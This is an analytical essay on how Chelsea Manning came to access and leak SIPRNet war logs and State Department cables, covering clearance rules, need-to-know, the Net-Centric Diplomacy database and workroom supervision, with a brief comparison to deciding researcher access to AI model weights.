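# Broad Access to Classified Networks, the Chelsea Manning Disclosures, and Access to AI Model Weights

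## Clearances, need-to-know and the Secret network

Chelsea Manning was a junior intelligence analyst in the US Army. While serving in Iraq in 2009 and 2010, she copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from a classified computer network and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. In *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, Manning (2013) told her court-martial that she enlisted in October 2007 for experience and college money, and that her recruiter suggested intelligence work because she liked geopolitics and computers. WikiLeaks released thousands of documents on the war in Afghanistan in late July 2010 and 400,000 reports from Iraq in late October, and began releasing State Department cables in late November, according to the dates in *Joint Statement for the Record*, which Takai and Ferguson (2011) gave the Senate on behalf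 of the Defense Department. The Army had already arrested Manning that May. In February 2013 she pleaded guilty to ten lesser charges, and prosecutors went to trial on the rest. In July a military judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge, but convicted her on most of the others, including counts under the Espionage Act. The judge sentenced her to 35 years in August. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison four months later.

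Companies that build AI models now face a version of the Army's problem. A model's weights are the enormous set of numbers adjusted during training until the model produces good outputs. Anyone who copies them and has enough computer chips can run the model without the company's permission, retrain it, and remove the safeguards the company trained in. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. But some research is very hard to do without the weights, such as working out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, or testing how easily further training removes its safeguards. A researcher might be allowed only to send the model questions, to run experiments on weights that stay on guarded machines, or to hold a copy. Companies have to decide which researchers should have access to the weights, and in what form. The US government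 had to make much the same decision about its secrets, for a far larger workforce, and it already had a rule on paper against letting cleared people read whatever they liked.

### What a clearance certifies

The United States classifies information by how much harm its release could do. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the harm, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt. Most of this order took effect in late June 2010, about a month after Manning's arrest, but the order it replaced used the same three levels. Executive Order 13526 is still in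 force, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, named it as the source of the current rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

This scheme grades each item individually. The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something the separate items don't, but that clause doesn't cover a collection of documents that are already Secret. A database of a quarter of a million Secret cables can therefore carry the same label as a single cable, even though losing the whole database would be worse.

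The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) defines a security clearance as a determination that a person is eligible for access to classified information, and adds that it doesn't grant access to any particular document. People can't apply on their own; a federal agency has to sponsor them. Investigators then look into the candidate's background, and officials weigh the findings against thirteen guidelines that cover such things as foreign ties, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. Under the standard set by the White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), a candidate's history must give positive evidence of loyalty, honesty, reliability and sound judgment, and officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

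That test is demanding, but it is mostly based on past behavior and gives only a rough forecast of how someone will behave in a war zone two years later. Under the older system, the government also reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances at least once every five years, and it has since been shifting to continuous automated record checks. Under either system, a clearance holder who turns against the rules without leaving a trace in any record will pass.

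The first official tally found over 4.2 million security clearances in 2010, more than a million above earlier estimates. A year later officials revised the 2010 figure to 4.7 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), a research group that follows secrecy policy. They had first counted only people with access to classified information, and then counted everyone eligible for it. The difference of half a million is probably a fair estimate of how many people were eligible but had no access. The Congressional Research Service puts the number of eligible people in October 2019 at about 4.2 million, nearly 1.4 million of them at the Top Secret level.

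### Need-to-know

The 1995 White House order, which was in force throughout Manning's service, requires anyone given access to classified information to be eligible, to have signed a nondisclosure agreement and to have a demonstrated need-to-know. Under the order, a person has a need-to-know when someone who already holds the information determines that they require access to "specific classified information" to carry out or assist a lawful government function.

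The word "specific" makes need-to-know a separate test from clearance. A clearance covers a whole level of secrets, while need-to-know concerns one person and one body of information, and it can end when the person changes jobs. Neither rank nor a Top Secret clearance entitles a colonel who plans supply routes in Korea to read a Secret cable about Tunisian politics, even though Secret is one level below Top Secret.

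Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told senators at a March 2011 hearing that the department bases a soldier's access on their mission and that Manning's rank of private was irrelevant. His testimony appears in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), the hearing record from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

The 1995 order also makes whoever holds the information responsible for confirming the other person's clearance, making sure the need exists, and challenging requests that look ill-founded. This works well enough when sharing means handing over a folder, because the holder can refuse each request. Whoever posts a document to a shared database decides once, in advance, for every possible reader, and readers can then open it without asking. The White House order of 2009 dropped the individual holder from the definition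 of need-to-know and referred instead to a determination "within the executive branch", which suits networks better but leaves it less clear who must make that determination.

The 2009 order also tells agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions, and to prevent unnecessary access. An agency can do both if someone works out who needs what, which is easy for some jobs. Takai and Ferguson said that a well-designed system could keep a financial analyst, for example, away from large amounts of intelligence data, but that a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data" to do the job.

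Manning's account of her work fits that description. She was an all-source analyst, who combines reporting of every kind, and she told the court that she "looked anywhere and everywhere for information", as her job required. If need-to-know covers whatever such an analyst might find useful, it excludes almost nothing. Limiting it to what today's assignment calls for would keep her from finding connections that nobody thought to look for, and investigators had blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001 on failures to make connections. Senator Susan Collins, who co-wrote the intelligence reform law of 2004, still told the 2011 hearing that the "need to share" must replace the "need to know".

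### Compartments

The government divides its most sensitive material into separate groups and opens each group only to people it has admitted by name, rather than relying on ordinary need-to-know. This practice is called compartmentation. The Congressional Research Service describes two main categories. Sensitive Compartmented Information concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs protect particular projects and policies. Both are usually Top Secret, though some special access programs may be only Secret. Both also require more of a candidate than an ordinary clearance does.

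Compartments hinder cooperation, and the 2009 White House order treats special access programs as exceptions. Only a few top officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access won't protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small", and the agency head must review each program every year. Unlike an ordinary shared database, which a cleared person can read until someone restricts it, a compartment stays closed to her until someone grants her access.

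### SIPRNet and JWICS

The military reports and cables came from SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, which Takai and Ferguson described in March 2011 as a classified internet. The Defense Department created it in the mid-1990s, mainly so that commanders and troops could share orders, plans and intelligence. By 2011 it connected about 2,000 of the department's locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in the department. That was roughly a tenth of everyone with a clearance, not counting users at other agencies whose classified networks were linked to it. Every user needed at least a Secret clearance, and physical barriers and encryption protected each connection. These defenses were all meant to keep unauthorized people off the network.

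SIPRNet worked much like the public web. Each military organization kept its classified material on its own local network and chose which parts to share with the rest of SIPRNet, mostly as web pages with search engines. An analyst in Baghdad could search for a subject and get links to material on any connected network, in any department, that granted her access. The owner of each site, rather than a central authority, decided what she should see.

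Many owners did restrict their sites, mostly with passwords. Ferguson told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that SIPRNet held operational, financial and personnel data as well as intelligence, and that passwords protected a lot of it. An owner who left a page without a password opened it to everyone on the network, whether or not they needed to know what was on it. Passwords are a clumsy way to enforce need-to-know across half a million people, since someone has to issue thousands of them and keep deciding who should have one. Takai and Ferguson listed the large amount of data with "little or no access controls" among the major causes of the leak.

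JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, is the more restricted counterpart to SIPRNet. It carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence and was built for the intelligence agencies rather than the military at large. In the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, Suzanne White, then deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that use of JWICS had grown greatly and that people now treated it as "the daily system", partly to avoid switching back and forth with SIPRNet. Requiring a higher clearance reduces the number of users, but it doesn't determine which documents each user needs.

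Senator Scott Brown, a lieutenant colonel in the National Guard, told the 2011 hearing that he often struggled to log on to military computers and couldn't understand how a private had obtained so much. Ferguson answered that Manning had been able to get the classified information that had no password on it. That included the State Department's cables, which the department had made available on SIPRNet at the request of defense and intelligence officials.

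## How State Department cables came to be on a military network

American embassies report to Washington in cables, formal written messages sent over secure channels. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in 2011 that cables contain candid assessments of conditions abroad. Other agencies use them for work such as promoting exports and supporting military operations. In 2004 most embassies had put only a small fraction of their cables on SIPRNet. By 2010 the network held about 250,000 cables, and any user could read them. The officials who arranged this were trying to fix a problem with need-to-know.

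### The case for sharing

The 9/11 Commission, an independent panel that investigated the attacks, reported in 2004 that resistance to sharing information was the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on every source. In one of its examples, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had information in January 2000 that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, who became one of the hijackers. The agency hadn't distributed the information, but other agencies could have got it by asking, and none did. In other cases, an agency shared what it knew only within a restricted compartment, or the rules didn't allow it to answer a request.

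The panel blamed need-to-know for all of these. The rule assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and often nobody can. An analyst won't request a report she has never heard of, and the official who holds it may not know that it bears on her work. The incentives made this worse, because officials risked prosecution or discipline for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to replace need-to-know with a "need-to-share" culture.

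The 9/11 Commission Report proposed sharing intelligence widely while still restricting access to the details. An agency would first write a report in its most shareable form, leaving out sources and methods, so that as many people as possible could see some version. A reader who wanted more could request it over the network. The system would grant or deny the request under the network's rules and record it in an audit trail. Agencies could search one another's databases, but access would be controlled for the data rather than for the whole network.

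Congress adopted much of this plan in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The act's provisions on sharing, now in the U.S. Code's *Homeland Security Information Sharing*, required the president to create an "information sharing environment" with direct and continuous online access. Agency heads had to promote a culture of sharing, partly by reducing over-classification and unnecessary requirements for the originator's approval. But the provisions also called for controls on access to data "rather than just systems and networks", along with audits and authentication (checking that users are who they claim to be). In 2007 Congress added that the environment should, as far as practicable, keep continuous, real-time audit records that nobody could alter.

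The act also covered only "terrorism information", which the U.S. Code defines as information about terrorist groups, their plans, finances and communications, and the threats they pose. The definition now also includes information about weapons of mass destruction. Most reporting on subjects such as a friendly country's coalition politics falls outside it. So neither the panel nor Congress had asked for a database of general diplomatic reporting that half a million people could read in full.

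### From Horizontal Fusion to Net-Centric Diplomacy

The Pentagon began the project that produced that database before either the act or the panel's report. Williams (2003), in *'Horizontal Fusion' Makes Troops Less Vulnerable, More Lethal*, described a Defense Department initiative to enable "net-centric" warfare, in which forces fight with information drawn from linked networks.

State had joined by the following spring. A cable to embassies, the State Department's *New Initiative Offers Posts Assistance to Improve Content on Classified Homepages* (2004), announced that State had money from Horizontal Fusion to publish more material on the classified web and make it easier for Defense's systems to reach that material. Many embassies already had pages on SIPRNet, but putting a cable there required "considerable clicking, cutting, and pasting", so staff rarely did it. State was developing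 a tool that would make adding a cable nearly as easy as dragging and dropping a file. It also offered up to 30 posts a scanner, training, and money to pay a diplomat's family member who had a clearance to load paper files.

The tedium of posting cables had probably worked as a crude filter, because people posted only the ones they thought were worth the trouble. Nobody seems to have designed a replacement. In April 2005 a team from State and its contractor, Creative Information Technology Inc. (CITI), installed a pilot version at the embassy in Cairo. Ponting and Uppuluri (2005) reported in *Net-Centric Diplomacy Trip Report, Cairo, April 10-11* that the team gave the cable-publishing program to the secretaries and family members who managed the embassy's page. The embassy posted a large number of cables during the two-day visit.

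Charlie Wisecarver, State's former chief technology officer, testified at Manning's court-martial in June 2013 that State's information-sharing program started in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and became Net-Centric Diplomacy (NCD) three years later, Courthouse News reported. The aim was to use SIPRNet to deliver State's "information for the war fighter". State's cables date NCD to 2004 or 2005, probably because it grew in stages. According to *WikiLeaks cable dump reveals flaws of State Department's information-sharing tool* (Warrick, 2010), the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence agreed in 2005 to pay for a new database, and State launched it in 2006.

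Wisecarver confirmed that CITI had the development contract but didn't give its size. The prosecutors cared about the money because they had to show that what Manning took was worth more than $1,000. Under cross-examination, Wisecarver conceded that budget requests contained some padding, saying "They'll shoot for the sky". His testimony is better evidence of how NCD ran than of why it was built. In *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables*, a report for Manning's supporters, Fuller (2013) noted that Wisecarver hadn't been involved in creating the database, although HuffPost said he oversaw the effort to digitize and share the cables.

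Many diplomats knew even less about NCD's origins. In The Foreign Service Journal (2011), Susan Johnson, president of the diplomats' professional association, asked whose idea it was for State to set it up, who chose the criteria for including classified reports, and whether the proposal had gone through the usual review.

### How a cable reached SIPRNet

Diplomats wrote cables on ClassNet, the State Department's Secret-level network. According to the department's *Networks* (2007), ClassNet carried the department's telegram system and gave users access to SIPRNet. The drafter of a cable chose a classification and then any captions, which are code words that show computers and people where a message may go. Under the department's *Telecommunications Handbook* (2004), drafters were to pick captions that suited the information's sensitivity and required distribution.

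Some captions restricted who could read a cable. NODIS, for "no distribution", marked the most sensitive messages between the president, the secretary of state and the head of an embassy. The State Department's *Telecommunications* (2008) barred anyone from passing these messages beyond the intended recipient without approval. Wisecarver also listed EXDIS, for executive distribution, and a few others. According to Fuller, Wisecarver testified that certain high-level markings kept documents out of NCD, which held nothing classified Top Secret.

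The State Department (2006) instructed embassies to put the caption SIPDIS, for "SIPRNet distribution", on all telegrams "appropriate for sharing with the broader US government community". A drafter could apply that test without thinking about any particular reader. Software then copied the captioned cables to NCD and to the embassy's SIPRNet page. Guidance from the State Department (2009) told drafters that these cables were posted automatically and that all government personnel with SIPRNet access could read them. Marguerite Coffey, who supervised State's response team after the leak, confirmed at a pretrial hearing that the NCD cables were the SIPDIS cables, according to Alexa O'Brien's *Transcript* (2012).

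So the main safeguard was the drafter's judgment, and by several accounts drafters used little of it. An unnamed State official told Warrick that embassy employees added the SIPDIS caption by rote, often without fully understanding it. "It wasn't clear what was to be shared or not shared", the official said. A cable with embarrassing material about the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, could therefore reach soldiers who had no use for it. Johnson wondered whether ambassadors and their staff realized that the caption made their audience "ridiculously large".

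State's own instructions had encouraged the drafters whom it conveniently blamed for carelessness after the leak. An embassy that put the SIPDIS caption on almost everything was doing roughly what Washington seemed to want. In 2006 the department told embassies that nearly 200 posts routinely used the caption, and a later cable that year, the State Department's *SIPDIS adds RSS, Advanced Search, and Concise Displays* (2006), put the number above 200. The State Department (2008) counted more than 175,000 cables published since 2005 and praised most posts for an excellent job of sharing. The confusion it acknowledged was over whether SIPDIS applied to unclassified reporting such as media summaries.

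A reader on SIPRNet could then search NCD by date, subject line or reference number, or subscribe to a feed of new cables. State had removed personal identifying information from the cables, except for names. According to HuffPost, Wisecarver testified that State required no authorization or authentication for the cables once they were on the network. Anyone with access to SIPRNet had access to NCD by default, and no person or program checked whether a cable was relevant to the reader's job. No mechanism stopped users from downloading the cables they found.

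At the hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Senator Susan Collins asked Kennedy how Manning, who was working on Iraq, could have had access to cables about countries unrelated to her duties. Kennedy replied that it would be a "grave mistake" for State to try to decide which private, lieutenant or commander in another agency should get which cable. He said State gave its reporting to the agency, which was responsible for controlling its own people's access.

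That position is reasonable, since State didn't know what work the half a million SIPRNet users did. But SIPRNet worked the opposite way, leaving the owner of each site to control access to it. Kennedy called NCD "a Defense Department database", while State's 2006 instruction to embassies had called it a State database. Each department could therefore say the other should have restricted access, and neither department restricted it.

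### The older distribution system

Throughout this period, State also used a system that matched cables to readers more closely. According to Kennedy's written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the system automatically sends cables to more than 65 agencies based on "profiled requirements" that the agencies supply, and each agency passes the cables on to its own staff. An agency that asked only for reporting on the drug trade, for example, wouldn't also receive a searchable archive of everything else. State distributed cables to its own offices in a similar way, so the France and Japan desks received different sets.

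Kennedy told the senators that State had posted some 250,000 cables to NCD and over the same period had sent 2.4 million to other agencies by other, older means. He didn't say whether a cable sent to five agencies counted once or five times, or how many of the NCD cables were also sent by the older means. Even so, most of the sharing clearly didn't depend on the open database, so State could distribute cables in large numbers without letting every recipient read the whole collection.

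But the older system required someone to predict what each agency would need, which was the defect the 9/11 Commission complained about. It also frustrated people inside State. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) criticized distribution controls for making it difficult, if not impossible, for a State employee to read even routine political and economic reporting from another region. An officer on the Japan desk who suspected a connection with events in France couldn't simply look up the reporting from there. NCD solved that problem, but a search tool for a few thousand analysts could have solved much of it with a far smaller audience.

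### Why Defense accepted the risk

Thomas Ferguson, the Pentagon intelligence official, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs why access had been so broad. "We took a risk", he said. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted their people to be able to access any database on SIPRNet, download what they needed and carry it on removable media to other networks, including those of allied forces. Many defense agencies inside the United States had blocked removable media for a decade or more, but speed took priority in the war zones.

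The systems in the war zones also lacked the security software that the Defense Department had started installing in 2008. By the time of the leak, about 40 percent of the department's systems in the United States had it. The war-zone systems had none, mainly because they varied and each would have needed separate work. Ferguson said officials had told themselves that the users had clearances and had passed background investigations, and that the department had focused mostly on outside intruders.

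The decision was partly sensible, since a unit planning a raid that night may well lose more by waiting for permission to copy a file than it gains in security. But that reasoning applies far better to operational reports from Iraq than to cables from embassies on other continents. Collins told Kennedy that the need for speed in the war zone didn't explain why an Army private could read cables that had nothing to do with it. It's also unclear how deliberately officials accepted the risk with NCD. Warrick reported that a few State officials had worried early on about unauthorized access, but mostly as a threat to individuals' privacy.

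Kennedy's explanation fits the history of NCD better. He said in his written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that after the 2001 attacks the government looked for technical solutions to the problem of sharing, and asked technical experts to remove the barriers. Agencies should have worked out what to share before deciding how to share it. The 2004 and 2005 cables about the project support him. They cover scanners, training and ease of publishing at length, but include very little about which readers needed which reports.

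Not everyone at the hearing blamed sharing for the breach. Kshemendra Paul, who managed the program that the 2004 act created, argued in his statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the breach was fundamentally the work of a "bad actor" who had allegedly violated the government's trust. That is true but incomplete, because the amount a bad actor can take depends on how much she can access. Senator Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman and a strong supporter of sharing, presumed that role-based access would have kept Manning from seeing so much, "if any at all".

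### Was the wide access useful?

NCD won plenty of praise before the leak. According to Warrick, it was a finalist for an Excellence in Government award in 2006. In January 2007 John Negroponte, then the Director of National Intelligence, congratulated State on making its cables available in a "timely, user-friendly way". In May 2010 Dennis Blair, a later Director, asked State to add emails between its officials to the database, but Secretary of State Hillary Clinton refused. The congratulations and the request suggest that senior intelligence officials valued NCD. But Negroponte's agency had led the push for sharing, and in the part of his letter that Warrick quoted, he praised how easily people could get the cables and cited no plot that anyone had uncovered with them.

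There's some evidence that people read State's material. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reported that some 180 embassies had pages on SIPRNet, which together drew more than a million visitors a month at the end of 2004, before NCD opened. The figure doesn't show how useful the visits were. Many may have led to useful discoveries, or most may have been people looking up staff lists, which the pages also carried.

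The senators gave stronger examples of the benefits of sharing in general. Lieberman told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that special forces and intelligence agencies had disrupted terrorist groups in Iraq and Afghanistan by working closely, and Collins credited sharing with helping to stop a plot to bomb the New York subway. These successes are good reasons for agencies to share intelligence, but neither senator linked them to NCD. The other witnesses cited no case in which a SIPRNet user had found something important in a cable that the older system wouldn't have delivered.

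One of Collins's examples of failure happened after the NCD database had been running for about three years. Someone gave an American embassy in Africa credible information about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. By her account, the information didn't reach the National Counterterrorism Center in time to put him on the No Fly List. Perhaps it never went into NCD, or perhaps nobody searched for it, just as nobody had asked for the information about al Hazmi. Either way, letting more people read cables doesn't ensure that the people who need a particular cable will read it.

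The best evidence would be records of what people looked up. Fuller reported that State's firewall logs recorded what Manning's computers searched for and clicked on in NCD. State could presumably have used such logs to find out which other units used the database and which countries they looked up. If most military users read only about the places where they served, State could have restricted them to those places with little effect on their work. But if analysts often found useful material far outside their assignments, State would have had a good reason to keep NCD open to them. No witness at the 2011 hearing cited such figures. Kennedy did say, more than three months after State cut off SIPRNet's access to NCD, that State was sharing its reporting with other agencies at the same rate as before.

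## The war logs: copying databases an analyst was expected to use

Manning could read the diplomatic cables because neither department had restricted them. But she needed access to the military reports, which she copied first, because the Army had sent her to Iraq to analyze them.

### What CIDNE held

Soldiers write a significant-activity report, or SIGACT, after an event such as a roadside bomb or a firefight. Manning, who compared these reports to a daily journal, told the court that a platoon leader typically radios a first report to company headquarters. The report then passes up through battalion, brigade and division to corps, and each level can add or correct details. The corps publishes the final version, usually within a day or two.

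The finished reports went into CIDNE, the Combined Information Data Network Exchange. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the region, used CIDNE to collect reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, with a separate database for each country. Each database held millions of records of more than a hundred types, including reports from human sources, studies of bombs, and notes on possible targets. Thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used the databases over SIPRNet. Joshua Ehresman, the warrant officer responsible for what Manning's section produced, called CIDNE a "historic record of everything that we have reported". His testimony appears in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *United States vs. PFC Bradley E. Manning* (2013), an unofficial transcript of the trial.

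Manning said she had unlimited access to both databases. She worked for a brigade at Forward Operating Base Hammer, east of Baghdad, where Captain Steven Lim took over the intelligence section in early 2010. Lim testified that analysts in a war zone used CIDNE every day (O'Brien, *US v Pfc. Manning, Captain Steven Lim, Brigade S2*). Manning studied the threat from Shia militias, who were attacking one to five times a day. She pulled records of past attacks, plotted them on maps and looked for patterns that might help predict the next ones.

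Analysts could not do that work by asking for one report at a time. Ehresman said they were supposed to gather "everything you can" from every source, and that no part of SIPRNet was off limits to them. An analyst who downloaded thousands of records was therefore doing what her superiors expected.

### A back-up made as trained

The laptops in the secure workroom were unreliable. Ehresman testified that the one Manning used crashed at least daily, and that downloading a single item could take from 20 minutes to five hours. Analysts who lost their work had to start again. Manning said the Army had taught her at Fort Drum, her home base in New York, to make back-ups. She kept copies on paper, on her laptops and on a shared network drive, and put larger sets of data on rewritable discs.

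Ehresman said the section also permitted analysts to copy material from SIPRNet onto discs, that this was common, and that no rule limited what they could copy. The section used discs to give material to Iraqi forces and to move files that were too big to email. O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Article 32 Pretrial, 12/19/11* reports that David Shaver, an Army computer crimes investigator, found that both of Manning's SIPRNet laptops had working disc-burning software, although their USB ports had been disabled, which blocked memory sticks.

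By her account, Manning at first saved only the SIGACTs from in or near her brigade's area, then decided it would be easier to save them all. Starting in late December 2009, she exported the Iraq reports one month at a time while she did other tasks, and then did the same with the Afghanistan reports. Each set took about a week. She didn't need the automated download tool that she later used on the cables.

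She compressed the files with WinRAR, a free program she had downloaded from the internet and moved to her SIPRNet laptop on a disc. All the SIGACTs from both wars then fit on one rewritable disc. Shaver later counted about 400,000 reports from Iraq and 91,000 from Afghanistan. Manning said she labeled the disc and kept it in the open in the workroom so anyone in the section could use it when the network was down.

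Manning's job clearly required the reports from eastern Baghdad and the nearby province of Diyala, and she could reasonably argue that she needed those from the rest of Iraq. For example, Ehresman said she had studied trends from past Iraqi elections. A type of bomb that appears in one city may well turn up in another, too.

The case for Afghanistan is much weaker. When her unit still expected to deploy there, Manning loaded Afghan reports into a tracking tool she was building. She removed them once the Army decided to send the unit to Iraq. She later copied the whole Afghan set, and told the court that she did so to be able to retrieve the reports whenever she needed them, but she named no task that required them.

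### Out of the room

On 8 January 2010 Manning put the disc in the cargo pocket of her uniform and walked out at the end of her shift. She copied the files onto her personal laptop in her living quarters and returned the disc at the start of her next shift. Ehresman described twelve-hour shifts, so the disc was probably gone for about half a day.

She then moved the files to a memory card for her camera and flew home on leave on 23 January. She told the court that she called the Washington Post, where a reporter didn't seem to take her seriously, and left a message at the New York Times that nobody returned. On 3 February, at her aunt's house in Maryland, she uploaded both sets of reports to WikiLeaks using Tor, software that hides where internet traffic comes from. She hoped the reports would start a public debate about the wars.

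Manning told the court that a single SIGACT isn't very sensitive, because within about three days the unit has usually moved on or the news is out. Lim agreed that the reports were outdated after 72 hours. That may be true of most reports about a firefight, but a person's name stays sensitive for longer. Manning wrote in a note sent with the files that they had already been "sanitized of any source identifying information". *US v Pfc. Manning, President Barack Obama* (O’Brien, 2011) recounts that after WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports, the New York Times searched a sample and found names or other identifying details of dozens of informants, possible defectors and others who were helping the coalition.

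### The prosecution's version

Prosecutors told the judge that Manning had "systematically harvested" the databases, as O'Brien recorded in *US v Pfc. Manning, Military Prosecutors Opening Statement at Trial on Charges*. They said she had started helping WikiLeaks in late November 2009, less than two weeks after she began work in the room. On their account, the copy was never really a back-up.

They had some good evidence of her early interest. Investigators found a file from the end of November with contact details for Julian Assange, the head of WikiLeaks. Manning also read an Army counterintelligence report about WikiLeaks that December. According to logs in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's transcript for 11 June 2013, one of her laptops opened the report on 1 December and 29 December, around the time she began exporting the SIGACTs. Manning admitted to researching WikiLeaks but said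 she did so mostly out of curiosity.

The prosecutors' evidence that Manning had already leaked a video of an airstrike in Afghanistan in November was weaker, and the judge acquitted her on that count. She had pleaded guilty to lesser versions of the war-log charges, but with later dates. She admitted to wrongly storing classified information from 8 January, while prosecutors had charged her with doing so from 1 November, according to O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Article 39(a) Session, 2/28/13, Providence Inquiry*.

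The dates on the files are harder to reconcile with her account. The Iraq file dates from 5 January and the Afghanistan file from 8 January, the day she took the disc home. Unless the second date reflects a later update, her colleagues had access to the full back-up for less than a day before she removed it. The note to the recipient dates from 9 January. Manning told the court that she had planned to use her leave to decide what to do with the files, and that she wrote the note while preparing to approach the Washington Post. But she seems to have written it two weeks before her leave began, so she had probably mostly decided by then. She may still have begun the export in late December as an honest back-up and changed her mind in early January.

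Prosecutors also said Manning tried to hide what she was doing, while she said she never hid the copying. They could both be right, because other analysts made similar discs, so she could make hers openly and had to conceal only its removal and what followed. A forensic examiner testified that someone erased her personal laptop's hard drive on 25 January, while she was on leave, and began wiping its free space six days later.

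Her motive in December matters less to people designing controls than it did to the court, because a colleague watching her export the reports would have seen the same thing whether she meant to protect her work or leak the reports.

### Supervision in the workroom

Manning worked nights at first, catching up on research that the day shift had no time for. Captain Barclay Keay, who supervised the night shift early in the deployment, said he had a "skeleton crew" of three soldiers, according to Courthouse News' *Witness Ties Bradley Manning to Wikileaks*. Ehresman testified that nobody directly replaced Keay after he left. The shift also lost its sergeant, and Daniel Padgett, then a specialist (a junior enlisted rank), had to take on more responsibility.

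The rules on discs depended on trust. Lim said that someone was supposed to review what soldiers copied, and that soldiers could take a disc out only for official purposes. When Manning's lawyer asked how the section enforced the second rule, Lim answered, "You trusted people". He agreed that unlabeled discs lay all over the room. Soldiers could also bring in music discs if they were new and unopened, so carrying a disc gave little reason for suspicion.

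Unapproved files and programs were just as common. Soldiers kept music, films and games on the shared classified drive. Solar Daily's *Lax security at Manning unit court told* reported that Captain Thomas Cherepko, who was in charge of the brigade's information security, deleted such files when he found them. According to the Press Herald, he knew of nobody the Army had disciplined for keeping them. Having an unapproved program such as WinRAR on a classified laptop was therefore not unusual.

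Several people had the job of preventing this. Cherepko should have completed a package of checks to accredit the network, but the Mail & Guardian reported that he hadn't, and that he had never filed one in his career. He admitted that the checks would have helped to reveal the network's weaknesses. O'Brien noted that Cherepko told the court he went into the workroom only occasionally, to fix problems or pick up officers for lunch. Lim had heard that the room had standard operating procedures but had never seen them. The defense expected Kyle Balonek, the sergeant appointed as the room's security representative, to say that he hadn't carried out those duties. Balonek declined to testify at the pretrial hearing, using his right not to incriminate himself.

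The Army's own inquiry, led by Lieutenant General Robert Caslen, found that Manning's immediate supervisors hadn't followed the procedures for the secure area, according to an official quoted in *Specialist Advised Not to Deploy Bradley Manning*, a 2011 Washington Post story by Jaffe and Nakashima. A second official described "gross negligence" in supervising her and said that proper security would have made the leak impossible. That probably goes too far, since a determined analyst could still have smuggled out some pages, though not half a million reports on paper.

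### Warnings before the copying

An official familiar with the inquiry told Jaffe and Nakashima that it found fault with how Manning's superiors handled later information, not with the Army for recruiting her or giving her a security clearance. At Fort Drum she had screamed at higher-ranking soldiers, and a mental health specialist recommended against sending her to Iraq. Jihrleah Showman, a former supervisor, testified that she too had repeatedly advised against it, according to AFP's *WikiLeaks suspect supervisor opposed deployment* (2011).

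Her commanders sent her to Iraq anyway. Officials told the news service McClatchy that the unit was short of analysts and hoped to deal with her disciplinary problems there, but that each commander then assumed another was handling them. *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6* (O'Brien, 2012) collects these accounts of the inquiry.

The most important warning came on 20 December 2009, days before Manning began exporting the reports. While Padgett was counseling her, after what Lim said was a late arrival, Manning flipped over a table and damaged a computer. Other soldiers restrained her. Her lawyer suggested she had been going for her weapon, but Padgett said she never moved toward the weapons. Her superiors took her to a behavioral health specialist and then let her keep working. Lim explained, "We needed analysis", but he also said he had heard only a mild version of the incident.

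Her lawyer said that her master sergeant, Paul Adkins, disabled her weapon that month because he was so worried about her mental health. She kept her access to SIPRNet. Adkins could have filed a "derog", a report of damaging information that can lead the Army to suspend a clearance. Lim said he would have filed one himself over the table incident, and that the section could have cut off her access immediately. He agreed that this might have prevented the later offenses.

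The Army took action against 15 people after the inquiry and reduced Adkins in rank. But the warnings were less clear than they can seem. Most of them concerned distress and outbursts, and many people go through such periods without leaking anything. Lim said he had known other soldiers with minor behavioral problems and hadn't permanently removed any of them. One earlier warning did concern secrecy. In 2008, according to the prosecution, Manning had to give a briefing titled "Operations Security" as a corrective exercise during her training.

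### Controls that fit the job

A limit on exports might have helped protect the war logs. A better background check or a stronger password wouldn't have, because Manning needed CIDNE for her work. The system could have let her search both databases but export only reports from Iraq, or only those from her brigade's area and the places relevant to her current task. Blocking exports of the Afghanistan reports alone would have protected 91,000 reports and barely affected her work. A tighter limit would have protected far more, but analysts with failing laptops would have had good reason to oppose it. Reliable machines and a backup maintained by the unit would have removed their best argument for making private copies.

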